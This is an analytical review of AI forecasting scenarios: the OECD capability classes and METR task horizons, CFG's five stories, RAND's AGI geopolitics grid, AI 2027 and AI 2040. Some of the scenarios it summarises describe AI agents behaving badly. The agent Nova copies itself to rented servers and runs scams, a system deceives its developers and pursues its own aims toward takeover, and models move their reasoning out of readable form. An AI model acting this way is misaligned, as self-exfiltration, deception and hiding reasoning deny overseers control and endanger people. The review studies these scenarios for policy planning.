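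Hobbs and colleagues also give each class a historical analogue. Passenger aircraft got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had made the easy discoveries. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing became cheaper at an ever faster rate from 2000 to 2020 as new methods replaced old ones. The analogues show that technologies can follow any of the four curves, but they give no reason to expect a particular one for AI. Airliners stopped getting faster because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound, and Hobbs and colleagues point to no comparable barrier for AI.

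### Nine scales of ability

The paper defines "more capable" using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts built the scales. Level 1 covers solved problems, such as retrieving web pages in a search engine, and level 5 means that AI reproduces every aspect of the human ability. AI reaches a level only if it performs reliably on everything up to that level. This helps explain why AI can answer expert science questions and still get a 2 for problem solving.

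The table gives the ratings for late 2024 and the scores that Hobbs and colleagues assign to each class in 2030.

| Ability | What it covers | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Understanding and producing speech and text | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | Reading and answering social cues, also in groups | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
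| Problem solving | Reasoning in many steps with mixed information | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | Producing valuable, new and surprising work | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Checking one's own reasoning and confidence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquiring, storing and retrieving knowledge | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | Interpreting varied and changing scenes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
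| Physical manipulation | Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | Acting independently in natural surroundings | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The scores rise unevenly from class to class. The slowdown class differs from the stall class on only four scales, but every score is higher in the accelerating class than in the continuing class, and social interaction is two levels higher. Averaging the scores would be a mistake because the levels mark differences in kind and the distances between them are unknown. The OECD concedes that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. For creativity and social interaction, it has few formal tests and relies on expert judgement.

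Hobbs and colleagues label the changes in score as changes "from 2025", but the OECD finalised the baseline ratings in November 2024. During 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and at the world finals of a university programming contest. In the stall class, systems resemble those of 2025 but keep the 2024 ratings. Either a year of rapid progress did not raise any ability by a full level, or the ratings were out of date. The OECD had planned its first update for the beginning of 2026.

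The scales can link the classes to jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a later working paper, compares the nine ratings with the abilities that each occupation demands and treats a small gap as a sign of exposure. At present the gap is smallest in routine information processing and administration. A labour ministry could replace the current ratings with the 2030 scores to see which occupations would become exposed in each class.

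### The eight variants

The four classes rest on the assumption that the nine abilities keep improving at their present relative speeds. There are good reasons to doubt this. Much progress now comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. It works best where a computer can check the answer, so mathematics and programming may improve much faster than teaching or negotiation. Robots lack good training data. Hobbs and colleagues therefore add two variants to each class.

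| Variant | Class | Difference from the class |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a narrow tool | Stalls | Problem solving 3 instead of 2 |
| Simple AI agents | Stalls | Metacognition 3 instead of 2 |
| Simple robots | Slows | Both physical scales 3 instead of 2 |
| Socially limited AI | Slows | Social interaction 2 instead of 3 |
| Forgetful AI | Continues | Memory and problem solving 3 instead of 4; social interaction 2 instead of 3 |
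| Digital-only AI | Continues | Vision 3 instead of 4; both physical scales 2 instead of 3 |
| Artificial general intelligence | Accelerates | Both physical scales 5 instead of 4 |
| Superintelligence | Accelerates | Above 5 on seven scales; 5 on both physical scales |

In the Forgetful AI variant, developers improve vision, creativity and self-monitoring but find no good substitute for continual learning. Systems can't use their long working memory or databases efficiently. This weakness also makes them worse at dealing with people, because they don't remember them properly, and at solving problems that depend on earlier context. Such a system might draft an excellent contract but never learn a law firm's habits. Employees valued for knowing their employer would then have safer jobs than the main class suggests.

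Digital-only AI leaves office staff as exposed as in the main class but has little effect on carers and builders. A government that planned retraining on the main class alone might steer people away from manual jobs that would have lasted.

Nine scales with five levels each allow nearly two million profiles (5⁹), and the OECD set contains twelve. Hobbs and colleagues do not claim to cover everything. Both variants of the accelerating class are more capable than the class itself, so no profile combines human-level reasoning with a serious weakness in, say, social skills. The profiles also omit timing. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that progress could be rapid until 2027 and then stop, but scores for 2030 alone can't distinguish that future from steady progress, which would give a government far more time to prepare.

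### Scaling and reasoning

AI progress would stall only if its main sources failed. The oldest is scale. Since 2010, the computing power (compute) used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year, and the amount of training data has grown 2.6-fold a year. Performance has improved predictably with both. Researchers call these relationships scaling laws, but they are patterns in past data and may not hold.

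By October 2025 some people thought the gains from scaling up models had diminished. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model and charged 15 times as much for its output as for GPT-4o's, yet people who compared answers side by side did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o. GPT-5 did no better in such comparisons, but it answered 99.6% of a set of competition mathematics questions correctly, against 42% for GPT-4o. Some of the specialists consulted thought that most users don't ask questions hard enough to reveal the difference. GPT-5 is weak evidence about scale in either direction, because OpenAI has not said how much compute it used.

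Training models to reason step by step produced much of the progress of 2024 and 2025. These gains seem to carry over to other kinds of task less well than gains from scale do. Compute for this training was growing about tenfold a year. Hobbs and colleagues expected that pace to last only until about 2026, after which reasoning training would take up nearly all the available training compute and could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

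Better algorithms are the remaining source of progress. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, accounted for more than a tenth of this gain in efficiency, and many smaller inventions accounted for the rest. Research could stop producing such gains, as it did in earlier "AI winters", but progress would stall only if algorithms, scale and reasoning training all fell short at about the same time. The paper's own counterarguments are that some innovation is likely and that scaling would still bring some improvement even if its returns weakened. On this evidence, the stall was the least plausible of the four classes even in 2025.

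Much less would have to go wrong for progress to slow. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models up to 2023 came from scale and only 5% to 40% from better algorithms. If companies could no longer afford to scale up, progress would lose its larger source. However, developers are spending heavily on targeted training in reasoning, social interaction and independent work, which could bring rapid gains even if each kind of training helps only with the tasks it targets.

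### Compute, energy and data

For AI progress to continue at its recent pace, its inputs probably have to keep growing. Hobbs and colleagues rely on an Epoch AI analysis, which concluded that by 2030 a company could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Training compute would reach roughly that level if it grew fourfold each year from GPT-4.

Electricity would probably be the first physical limit, around 2030. The largest training run might then draw about 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 for all US data centres together and an average of 477 for the whole country. No local grid could easily supply that much, so developers would have to spread the run over several regions, as Google did with an earlier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs for some 30 governments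 and several international bodies, gives a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts. American power projects are likely to suffice for runs of about 10 gigawatts, according to the report. Physical supply therefore looks adequate until the end of the decade, though with little to spare at the upper end of the range.

Water is a local constraint on data centres. Google stopped work on a data centre in Chile over concerns about its water use, and a cluster in Iowa reportedly used 6% of its district's supply in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4. Newer designs recirculate water in a closed loop, so this constraint should ease if companies are willing to pay for them.

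The training sets of leading models are growing faster than the amount of text on the web. A growing share of web text is also AI-generated, and training on it can make later models worse. Developers can turn to video and audio, or have models generate practice problems with checkable answers. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that data sets can probably keep growing until 2030. But these substitutes work better for some abilities than for others, which is another reason to take the variants seriously.

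Funding may be the weakest part of the case for the continuing class. Each numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times the compute of the one before. Chips give only about 30% more performance per dollar each year, so the cost of compute for training a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. Forecasters expected the five biggest-spending American technology companies to invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. That spending shows confidence, although part of it pays for serving existing customers. Investors will keep paying only if models keep improving in ways that customers value. The paper's main argument against this class is that more money might not fix the shortcomings in continual learning and creativity.

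### Coding assistants and faster research

Progress would accelerate if AI sped up the development of better AI. Hobbs and colleagues report randomized trials of AI coding assistants with conflicting results. At Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with an assistant completed 26% more tasks. In another trial, assistants improved completion time by 30% with no loss of quality. But experienced developers in a further trial worked about 20% more slowly with AI on the kind of software they knew best, though they believed it had made them faster.

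The paper does not explain the conflict. Experts on a piece of software may gain less from help and lose more time checking it. All the trials tested tools from 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about the much stronger systems of late 2026. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed remains more relevant, because it casts doubt on any company's claim that relies on what its staff report.

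When AI speeds up programming, it also speeds up research, but by less. If programming takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it 26% faster, the team as a whole speeds up by less than 12%, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. Researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need scarce compute, and good ideas may become harder to find once the easy ones are gone.

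However, AI can contribute to research more directly. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to propose many algorithms, tests them automatically and develops the best ones further. It has improved algorithms used to train AI. This is stronger evidence for acceleration than the trials, although the method works only where a program can score the result. In a pilot study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years of progress in two years, while skilled general forecasters gave an 8% chance.

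### Extending the task horizon

An annex to the OECD paper translates the classes into task horizons. Hobbs and colleagues took figures for seven kinds of task from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which converts the results of various benchmarks into human working time. They then extended each trend to mid-2030 by a simple rule:

- **Stalls:** the horizon doubles once more and stops.
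- **Slows:** each doubling takes 30% longer than the last.
- **Continues:** the doubling time stays the same.
- **Accelerates:** each doubling comes 10% faster than the last.

All the horizons below are for 50% success.

| Task | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | 1 day | >1 month | 1 month | >1 month |
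| Mathematics | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 3 hours | 17 days | >1 month | >1 month |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | >1 month |
| Driving | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |
| Using a computer by sight | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours | >1 month | >1 month |
| Web navigation | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | >1 month |
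| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | >1 month |

The annex counts days and months as 24-hour days, not working days. It defines a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which is more than four months' work for someone on a 40-hour week. The 24 days for software are likewise 14 weeks of full-time work. Readers who mistake these figures for working time will greatly underestimate what the continuing class implies.

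Hobbs and colleagues report no horizon longer than one month, because they think the measure stops being useful there. The limit is sensible, but it hides most of the difference between the two fastest classes. It also seems to have caused a slip in the row for science questions, where the horizon looks longer if progress slows than if it continues, although both are over the limit.

Some of the results are hard to believe. The time horizon for using a computer by sight starts far below the one for software engineering, yet overtakes it by 2030 if progress continues, only because it doubles every four months instead of every seven. METR warns that the result for any individual benchmark is "fairly noisy", and a small error in the doubling time soon becomes a large error in the projected horizon. If the computer-use horizon doubled every five months instead of every four, it would be an eighth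 as long after five years.

The phrase "progress continues" is ambiguous because either of two growth rates could fairly count as a continuation of the trend. In January 2026, METR confirmed that the horizon for software tasks had doubled every seven months on average, but in the comparison that the annex uses, METR had put the recent doubling time at about four months. Over five years, the horizon would grow 380-fold at the slower rate and 33,000-fold at the faster one.

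### What "10% faster" implies

The rule for acceleration sounds modest, but it has a startling consequence. Let the first doubling take d months and each later one r times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

T(n) = d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹ = d(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

For software d is 7 and r is 0.9, so

T(n) = 70 (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and T(n) approaches 70 months without ever reaching it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 70 months. If the first doubling began in October 2025, the task horizon would become infinite in August 2031. (If "10% faster" means a 10% higher speed instead of a 10% shorter time, r is 1/1.1 and the limit is 77 months.)

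After five years, T(n) = 60 months, so 0.9ⁿ = 1/7 and n = ln 7 / ln(1/0.9), or about 18.5 doublings. A constant seven-month doubling time gives 60/7, or about 8.6 doublings. The same formula with r = 1.3 covers the slowdown.

| Class | Doublings in five years | Growth of the horizon | Software horizon, starting from 137 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1 | 2-fold | 4.6 hours |
| Slows | 4.9 | 29-fold | 66 hours |
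| Continues | 8.6 | 380-fold | 870 hours |
| Accelerates | 18.5 | 363,000-fold | 830,000 hours |

After three years the accelerating horizon is about three times as long as the constant one, a difference that would be hard to detect given METR's wide error margins. After five years it is about 950 times as long, equal to some 400 years of one person's work. A government that waited for clear evidence of acceleration might get it only when little time remained.

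The outcome depends heavily on how much faster each doubling comes than the last. At 3%, the horizon would grow 870-fold in five years, little more than twice as much as with no acceleration. At 30%, it would become infinite within two years. Hobbs and colleagues call their 10% "relatively arbitrary" and give alternative arrival dates for the accelerating class: 2027 at 30%, 2034 at 3% and 2037 with constant doubling. They don't say what horizon counts as arrival, but the dates fit a threshold of about 20 doublings. That millionfold increase would take the horizon far beyond the one month up to which they consider the measure useful, so the dates deserve little weight. Outside reviewers criticized in detail the same 10% assumption in *AI 2027*, a narrative from the AI Futures Project.

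A less obvious weakness is that the speed-up applies per doubling, not per year. With r at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time. For science questions that is 25 months, so the horizon would become infinite before the end of 2027. For driving it is 200 months, or nearly 17 years, which is why the annex shows the same one-day horizon for driving whether progress continues or accelerates. If AI researchers discovered better ways to train AI, many fields would presumably benefit at around the same time. A more convincing model would shorten the doubling times in all fields together as time passes.

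The formula produces an infinite task horizon, but Hobbs and colleagues do not predict one. They treat the extrapolation as an illustration and one input among several. The case for the accelerating class depends on whether AI can do AI research, and the formula does not strengthen it.

### The set in the International AI Safety Report

The four classes reached a wider audience through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writers worked with the OECD on them. Its chapter on what AI can do gives each class a description, a path from 2025 and the historical analogue. The report compares AI to a useful assistant in the slowing class, an expert collaborator in the continuing class and a human remote worker in the accelerating class. It uses the four classes to argue that governments need contingency plans for several futures, but recommends no particular policies.

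The chapter omits the nine scores and the eight variants. A reader who knows the scenarios only from this version would think that AI becomes more or less capable as a whole, and would not learn about Forgetful AI. The chapter adds that experts hardly agree on which path is most likely. That is fair in general, but the specialists Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected AI in 2030 to be at the level of the slowing or continuing class, which a planner would have found useful to know.

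Some figures in the chapter also need careful reading. It projects from the seven-month doubling trend that AI will complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030, but its description of continued progress has AI completing tasks that last a month. These figures are closer than they seem, because a 30-minute horizon at 80% success, doubled every seven months for five years, reaches 190 hours, which is about eight 24-hour days or nearly five 40-hour work weeks. The chapter's figures for growth in training compute to 2030 are harder to reconcile. Its opening summary gives 125-fold growth and its main text about 3,000-fold, which correspond to fivefold annual growth over three years and five years respectively.

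Both publications describe all four classes as plausible, but a government should count that as one judgement because the publications are not independent. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed Bengio, among other specialists, and members of the report's writing team contributed to the OECD paper.

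## Written scenarios from think tanks

The OECD's four classes describe what AI systems can do in 2030 but leave out who builds the systems, who steals them and how governments react. Think tanks supply these details in written stories. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote five stories, each with two endings. RAND sketched eight possible worlds but didn't date them. The AI Futures Project writes one long story at a time and dates every major event.

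### Five stories with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published its scenarios, *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, in July 2025. The scenarios are based on nine yes-or-no factors, which CFG defines precisely enough that people could later agree on whether most of them had come true.

| Factor | Counts as "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably plans and completes well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
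| Automated AI research | AI could speed up the whole research process at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills over a million people |
| Scalable alignment | Developers know how to make AI share their goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
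| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the most advanced AI |

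The Centre thinned out the 512 possible combinations by morphological analysis and published four of its rules. They exclude futures in which:

- the US and China race for strategic advantage, but AI can't automate AI research;
- alignment remains unsolved, but AI can't automate AI research, because weaker AI does less harm if it has the wrong goals;
- there is a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, but no multilateral agreement;
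- powerful open-weight models exist, but nobody misuses them on a large scale.

If these were the only rules, 210 combinations would remain. The first two rules leave five of the eight ways to combine their three factors, the next leaves seven of eight, and the last leaves three of four, which gives 512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210. AI can automate AI research in 168 of the 210 (80%), compared with half of the original 512, so the rules make fast progress more common in the set. The Centre then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines by discussion, so the sorting probably depended more on judgement than on logic.

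The rule on open-weight models is the hardest to defend. The Centre left out the excluded futures because it thought misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it considers them unlikely. But a government considering a ban on powerful open models needs to know what it would lose if those models turned out to be mostly harmless.

Because the Centre published its rules, readers can find mistakes in them. For example, it defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, but describes it as at least a year when explaining the rule on front-runners. The rule makes sense only with the original definition, since an American company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China.

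The stories themselves are in CFG's *The future of AI*, with a list of baseline assumptions for each.

| Scenario | Progress | Main assumptions | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | Good training data run out, agents stay unreliable, firms adopt AI slowly and investors lose interest | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | Gradual | Agents are capable but need supervision, computing power decides who leads, and a few American giants dominate | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
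| Diplomacy | Fast | AI speeds up its own improvement, developers struggle to control it, and a public incident leads to cooperation | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | Fast | The US and China treat AI as the key to military power, and neither can verify what the other is doing | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Takeoff | Fast | AI fully automates AI research by about 2028, and superintelligence follows | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

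Each story follows a single path until 2027 or later and then branches. In Plateau, the leading company bets on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one branch, A Bright Winter, the new system is only slightly better, AI shares collapse, and society gets time to adapt to cheap, modest tools. In another, Decentralised Mayhem, the training run succeeds. Four months later, a rival releases an open-weight model of similar ability, outsiders break its safeguards, and criminals use it to attack shops, logistics networks and town governments.

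This second ending contradicts the scenario's baseline. CFG assumes in Plateau that AI hits a hard ceiling and agents never become reliable, but Decentralised Mayhem begins when an agent becomes reliable. Anyone using the scenarios for a stress test therefore needs to check which stated assumptions still hold at the end of each scenario.

In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams, before its developer shuts it down. The shock leads governments to cooperate, and in 2029 the US and China agree not to let companies release more capable models. In Licensed Utopia, researchers then learn to detect deception in AI systems, and dozens of countries sign a treaty that licenses a few companies to build advanced AI. World economic growth reaches 7% a year. In Unstable Pause, the best systems no longer reason in readable language,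 and outside scientists can't access them. In 2031 both governments announce limited trials of AI researchers. They present the trials as confidence-building measures, while their generals use them to gain an advantage.

Arms Race is probably more useful to a foreign ministry than Plateau or Diplomacy because its fork depends on political choices. The forks in the other two depend largely on whether a piece of research succeeds, which governments can fund but not decide. In Arms Race, China proposes a joint pause on military AI in July 2028 and links it to its own actions in the Taiwan Strait. The US refuses because it cannot verify a pause. In the Hot War ending, Chinese troops land in Taiwan a month later, while the Multipolar World ending is a wary standoff.

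The British scenarios leave out new domestic policy, but CFG's stories include many new policies, such as summits, export controls, bans on open models, and a European research body. These make the stories more believable as history but harder to use for testing policy, because an official who wants to try out a new European law on Big AI first has to remove the European laws already in the story.

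### Eight geopolitical outcomes

RAND's scenarios address the narrower question of who would gain power if someone built AGI. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They looked for the futures with the largest effects rather than the most likely ones, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation.

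| | AGI empowers the US | AGI empowers US adversaries | AGI weakens both | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The grid's rows describe a cause, the kind of development, and its columns describe the result, who wins. The usual scenario grid crosses two uncertain causes instead. Pavel and colleagues filled each cell by asking what else would have to be true for that kind of development to produce that winner, and they list the answers as key assumptions after each scenario. They call this assumption-based planning, a RAND technique for finding the beliefs a plan depends on and the early signs that those beliefs are failing.

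The grid can't show which outcome is more likely, because each cell contains exactly one scenario. Pavel and colleagues say the degree of centralisation is a crucial determinant of the outcome, and their interviewees often said the same. The grid is not evidence for this, because both rows contain all four outcomes.

In Cold War 2, the US and China develop roughly equal AGI despite trying to deny each other chips and research. Each tries to lock other countries into its own systems, and autonomous ships and aircraft raise the risk of an accidental war around Taiwan. The scenario assumes that more than one country can build AGI but that only large firms and states can afford to. Neither side wins, but the scenario appears in the column for US adversaries because Pavel and colleagues compare power with what it was before AGI, and the US has lost its lead. They considered a separate column for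 futures in which both powers gain on the rest of the world, which would have been the most interesting one for countries such as India or Brazil, but merged those futures into the first two columns.

The New '90s is named after the decade when the US had no serious rival. In this scenario, American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government, and everyone else is more than a year behind. The scenario mainly assumes that AI favours attackers, for instance because it is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them. The US government therefore takes direct control of development instead of letting the technology spread. In another scenario, Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, defence keeps pace with attack, so the US and its allies can let many companies use AGI freely. American policy in the two scenarios depends on whether AI helps attackers more than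 defenders, a technical question that researchers can study now. The New '90s also assumes that the US depends far less on other countries than it does in the coalition scenario, which is bold because Taiwan makes most advanced chips.

In The Corked Bottle, a malfunctioning AI damages critical infrastructure, and the frightened great powers sign a treaty that limits AGI development and opens data centres to inspectors. Inspection is patchy, so the US and China both keep working in secret while watching each other for suspicious scientific breakthroughs. For this to happen, the accident must come early enough, and AGI must stay too expensive for smaller groups to build. The scenario fits badly in the halt column, because Pavel and colleagues define a halt as an outcome in which AGI has no effect on geopolitics, and here the prospect of AGI dominates relations between the great powers.

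Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed mainly AI experts, whose blind spots may have carried over into the scenarios. They make no policy recommendations. Their vignettes describe very different worlds in about half a page each and explain little about how any of them would come about.

### AI 2027: from automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* is a story that follows one course of events in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record. The team extrapolated trends, ran war games and asked experts for comments. They wrote one period at a time, each following from the last, until they reached an ending, and then scrapped the draft and started again.

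The story centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains AI to do AI research. The causal chain has four main links:

1. In early 2026, AI that writes code makes OpenBrain's progress on better training methods 50% faster.
2. In March 2027, a new system outdoes the best human programmers, and the company runs 200,000 copies of it. Progress becomes only about four times as fast as without AI, because experiments still need scarce computing power.
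3. By September 2027, a further system outdoes the best human researchers as well. It chooses better experiments, and progress becomes about 50 times as fast, so that a year's worth takes roughly a week.
4. By the end of 2027, this research produces superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at every mental task.

The argument depends mostly on the step from link 2 to link 3. If computing power limits research no matter how clever the researchers are, AI could automate all programming without causing an intelligence explosion. CFG's Big AI describes this alternative. The two scenarios agree about early 2026 but differ completely about 2028. In both, AI agents speed up research by 50% in the early stages, but in Big AI they never learn to come up with promising hypotheses, and the companies turn to selling products.

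Meanwhile, China steals one of OpenBrain's models, which makes the American government reluctant to slow down. In autumn 2027, researchers find signs that their best system is deceiving them, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, they keep using it, and the system builds a successor to serve its own aims. In 2030, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, they shut the system down, return to models whose reasoning people can read, and eventually build superintelligence that obeys the committee. Humanity survives, but the committee's few members hold more power than any government in history. The team wrote this ending second, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and does not recommend it as a plan.

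Kokotajlo and Lifland state that the scenario shows "something like our mode", while the team's median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. These can be several years apart. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. Even though 2027 is the most likely year, this forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive then.

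The team originally put this statement in a footnote and later moved it to the foreword to make its views clearer. By then, many people had taken the 2027 in the title for a firm prediction. The scenario's readers included Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Outsiders have since audited the model behind the dates, and the team has revised the dates.

### AI 2040: a recommended future

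*AI 2040: Plan A* appeared on 9 July 2026. Its six named authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Hamamoto (2026) points out in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario, that Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, although press reports usually name Kokotajlo first. Scott Alexander rewrote some passages but is not a listed author.

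The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Larsen and his colleagues chose a policy and wrote out the future they expect it to produce, whereas the British scenarios give officials a fixed future on which to try out different policies.

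Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes the US government makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would and tries to thwart America when that serves its interests. China therefore needs its own reasons to agree. In the story, it has the same fears of unrest and loss of control as the US, and it is losing the race, so an enforced draw would suit it.

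The plan unfolds roughly as follows:

- **2029:** The US proposes a deal and China accepts. Companies declare their AI chips, inspectors check them, and all new training stops for a time while existing models keep running.
- **2030:** Research resumes under four principles. Countries slow down when safety requires it, developers publish nearly all their research, many companies catch up with the leaders, and governments keep the ability to undo what they have built.
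- **2035:** AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the countries stop making it more capable.
- **2035–2040:** Vast numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while other AI systems and people watch them.
- **2040:** Regulators judge that AI is trustworthy, hand much of the control over to it and allow a careful advance to superintelligence.

Neither side has to trust the other, because training the best AI requires huge numbers of chips that come from very few factories. By the end of the first year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's computing power for AI. That would still be about 2.8 million H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, based on Hamamoto's report that 0.001% equals about 2,800. The plan's safety depends on how slowly a secret project of that size would progress. Alexander,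 who puts the hidden share at 1.5%, relays an estimate that such a project would take more than a decade before it could give a country a decisive advantage. Members of the team had different intuitions about such projects and remain quite uncertain.

That estimate also limits the delay. Arms control agreements can fail. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Hidden projects also catch up, and better chips and methods may one day allow a university laboratory to train dangerous AI. Larsen and his colleagues therefore want to go slowly enough to solve alignment but finish before the agreement fails.

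Another safeguard covers the possibility that the deal collapses early. Computing power keeps growing during the slowdown, so a renewed race would be even faster than the one the deal had stopped. China therefore builds its new data centres in Canada, and the US builds its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily seize them. If the deal breaks down, each owner would destroy its machines before its rival could capture them. This plan requires both governments to place their most valuable industry within reach of an enemy's army.

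Life would still change quickly during this slowdown. Hamamoto reports economic growth of about 50% in 2032 and a payment to every American adult that rises from $45,000 that year to about $1 million in 2035. In Alexander's account, the payment starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo, report that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, whereas Hamamoto reports an employment rate of 17% in 2038. The team has kept revising the scenario since its release, and precise figures of this kind deserve little weight.

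The scenario also sketches other plans more briefly, and Lifland estimated how each would turn out if the US attempted it starting in early 2029. Hamamoto reproduces Lifland's figures, along with the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan happening.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding a hostile AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
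| B: sabotage China's AI and use the lead for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulate at home | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company uses part of its lead for safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. His figures still imply a 28% chance of a hostile takeover under the recommended plan. Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez and Cox a lower figure, about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and compared the plan to Russian roulette with everyone's lives. The case for Plan A therefore depends entirely on its being better than the alternatives, and it fails if a better one exists. One candidate is Plan S, an indefinite halt, which Lifland's comparison leaves out. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a team member wrote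 that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". According to the same discussion, the sketches of the other plans are less detailed and end ambiguously, so readers can't compare the stories on equal terms.

### One path or many

Writing out a single path in detail exposes gaps that a summary would hide. In an early version of *AI 2040*, the team wanted the US and China to agree on a pause before AI could outdo human programmers. When they put the events in order, they noticed that much of the technology needed to verify the pause did not exist yet. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and gave verification a higher priority in their own policy work.

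Outsiders can check a dated path too. If AI speeds up research by 50% but never by a factor of four, critics can point to the step in *AI 2027* that failed. In 2021, Kokotajlo had written a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026 that could be checked in the same way. He correctly predicted the rise of chatbots, American controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million. RAND's eight worlds have no dates, so readers can only test their separate assumptions, such as whether advanced AI remains expensive.

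Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from those before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Readers tend to think added detail makes a scenario more likely, because a vivid account is easier to believe than a vague one. A plan that works only if one scenario comes true is therefore a poor plan, however carefully worked out the scenario is.

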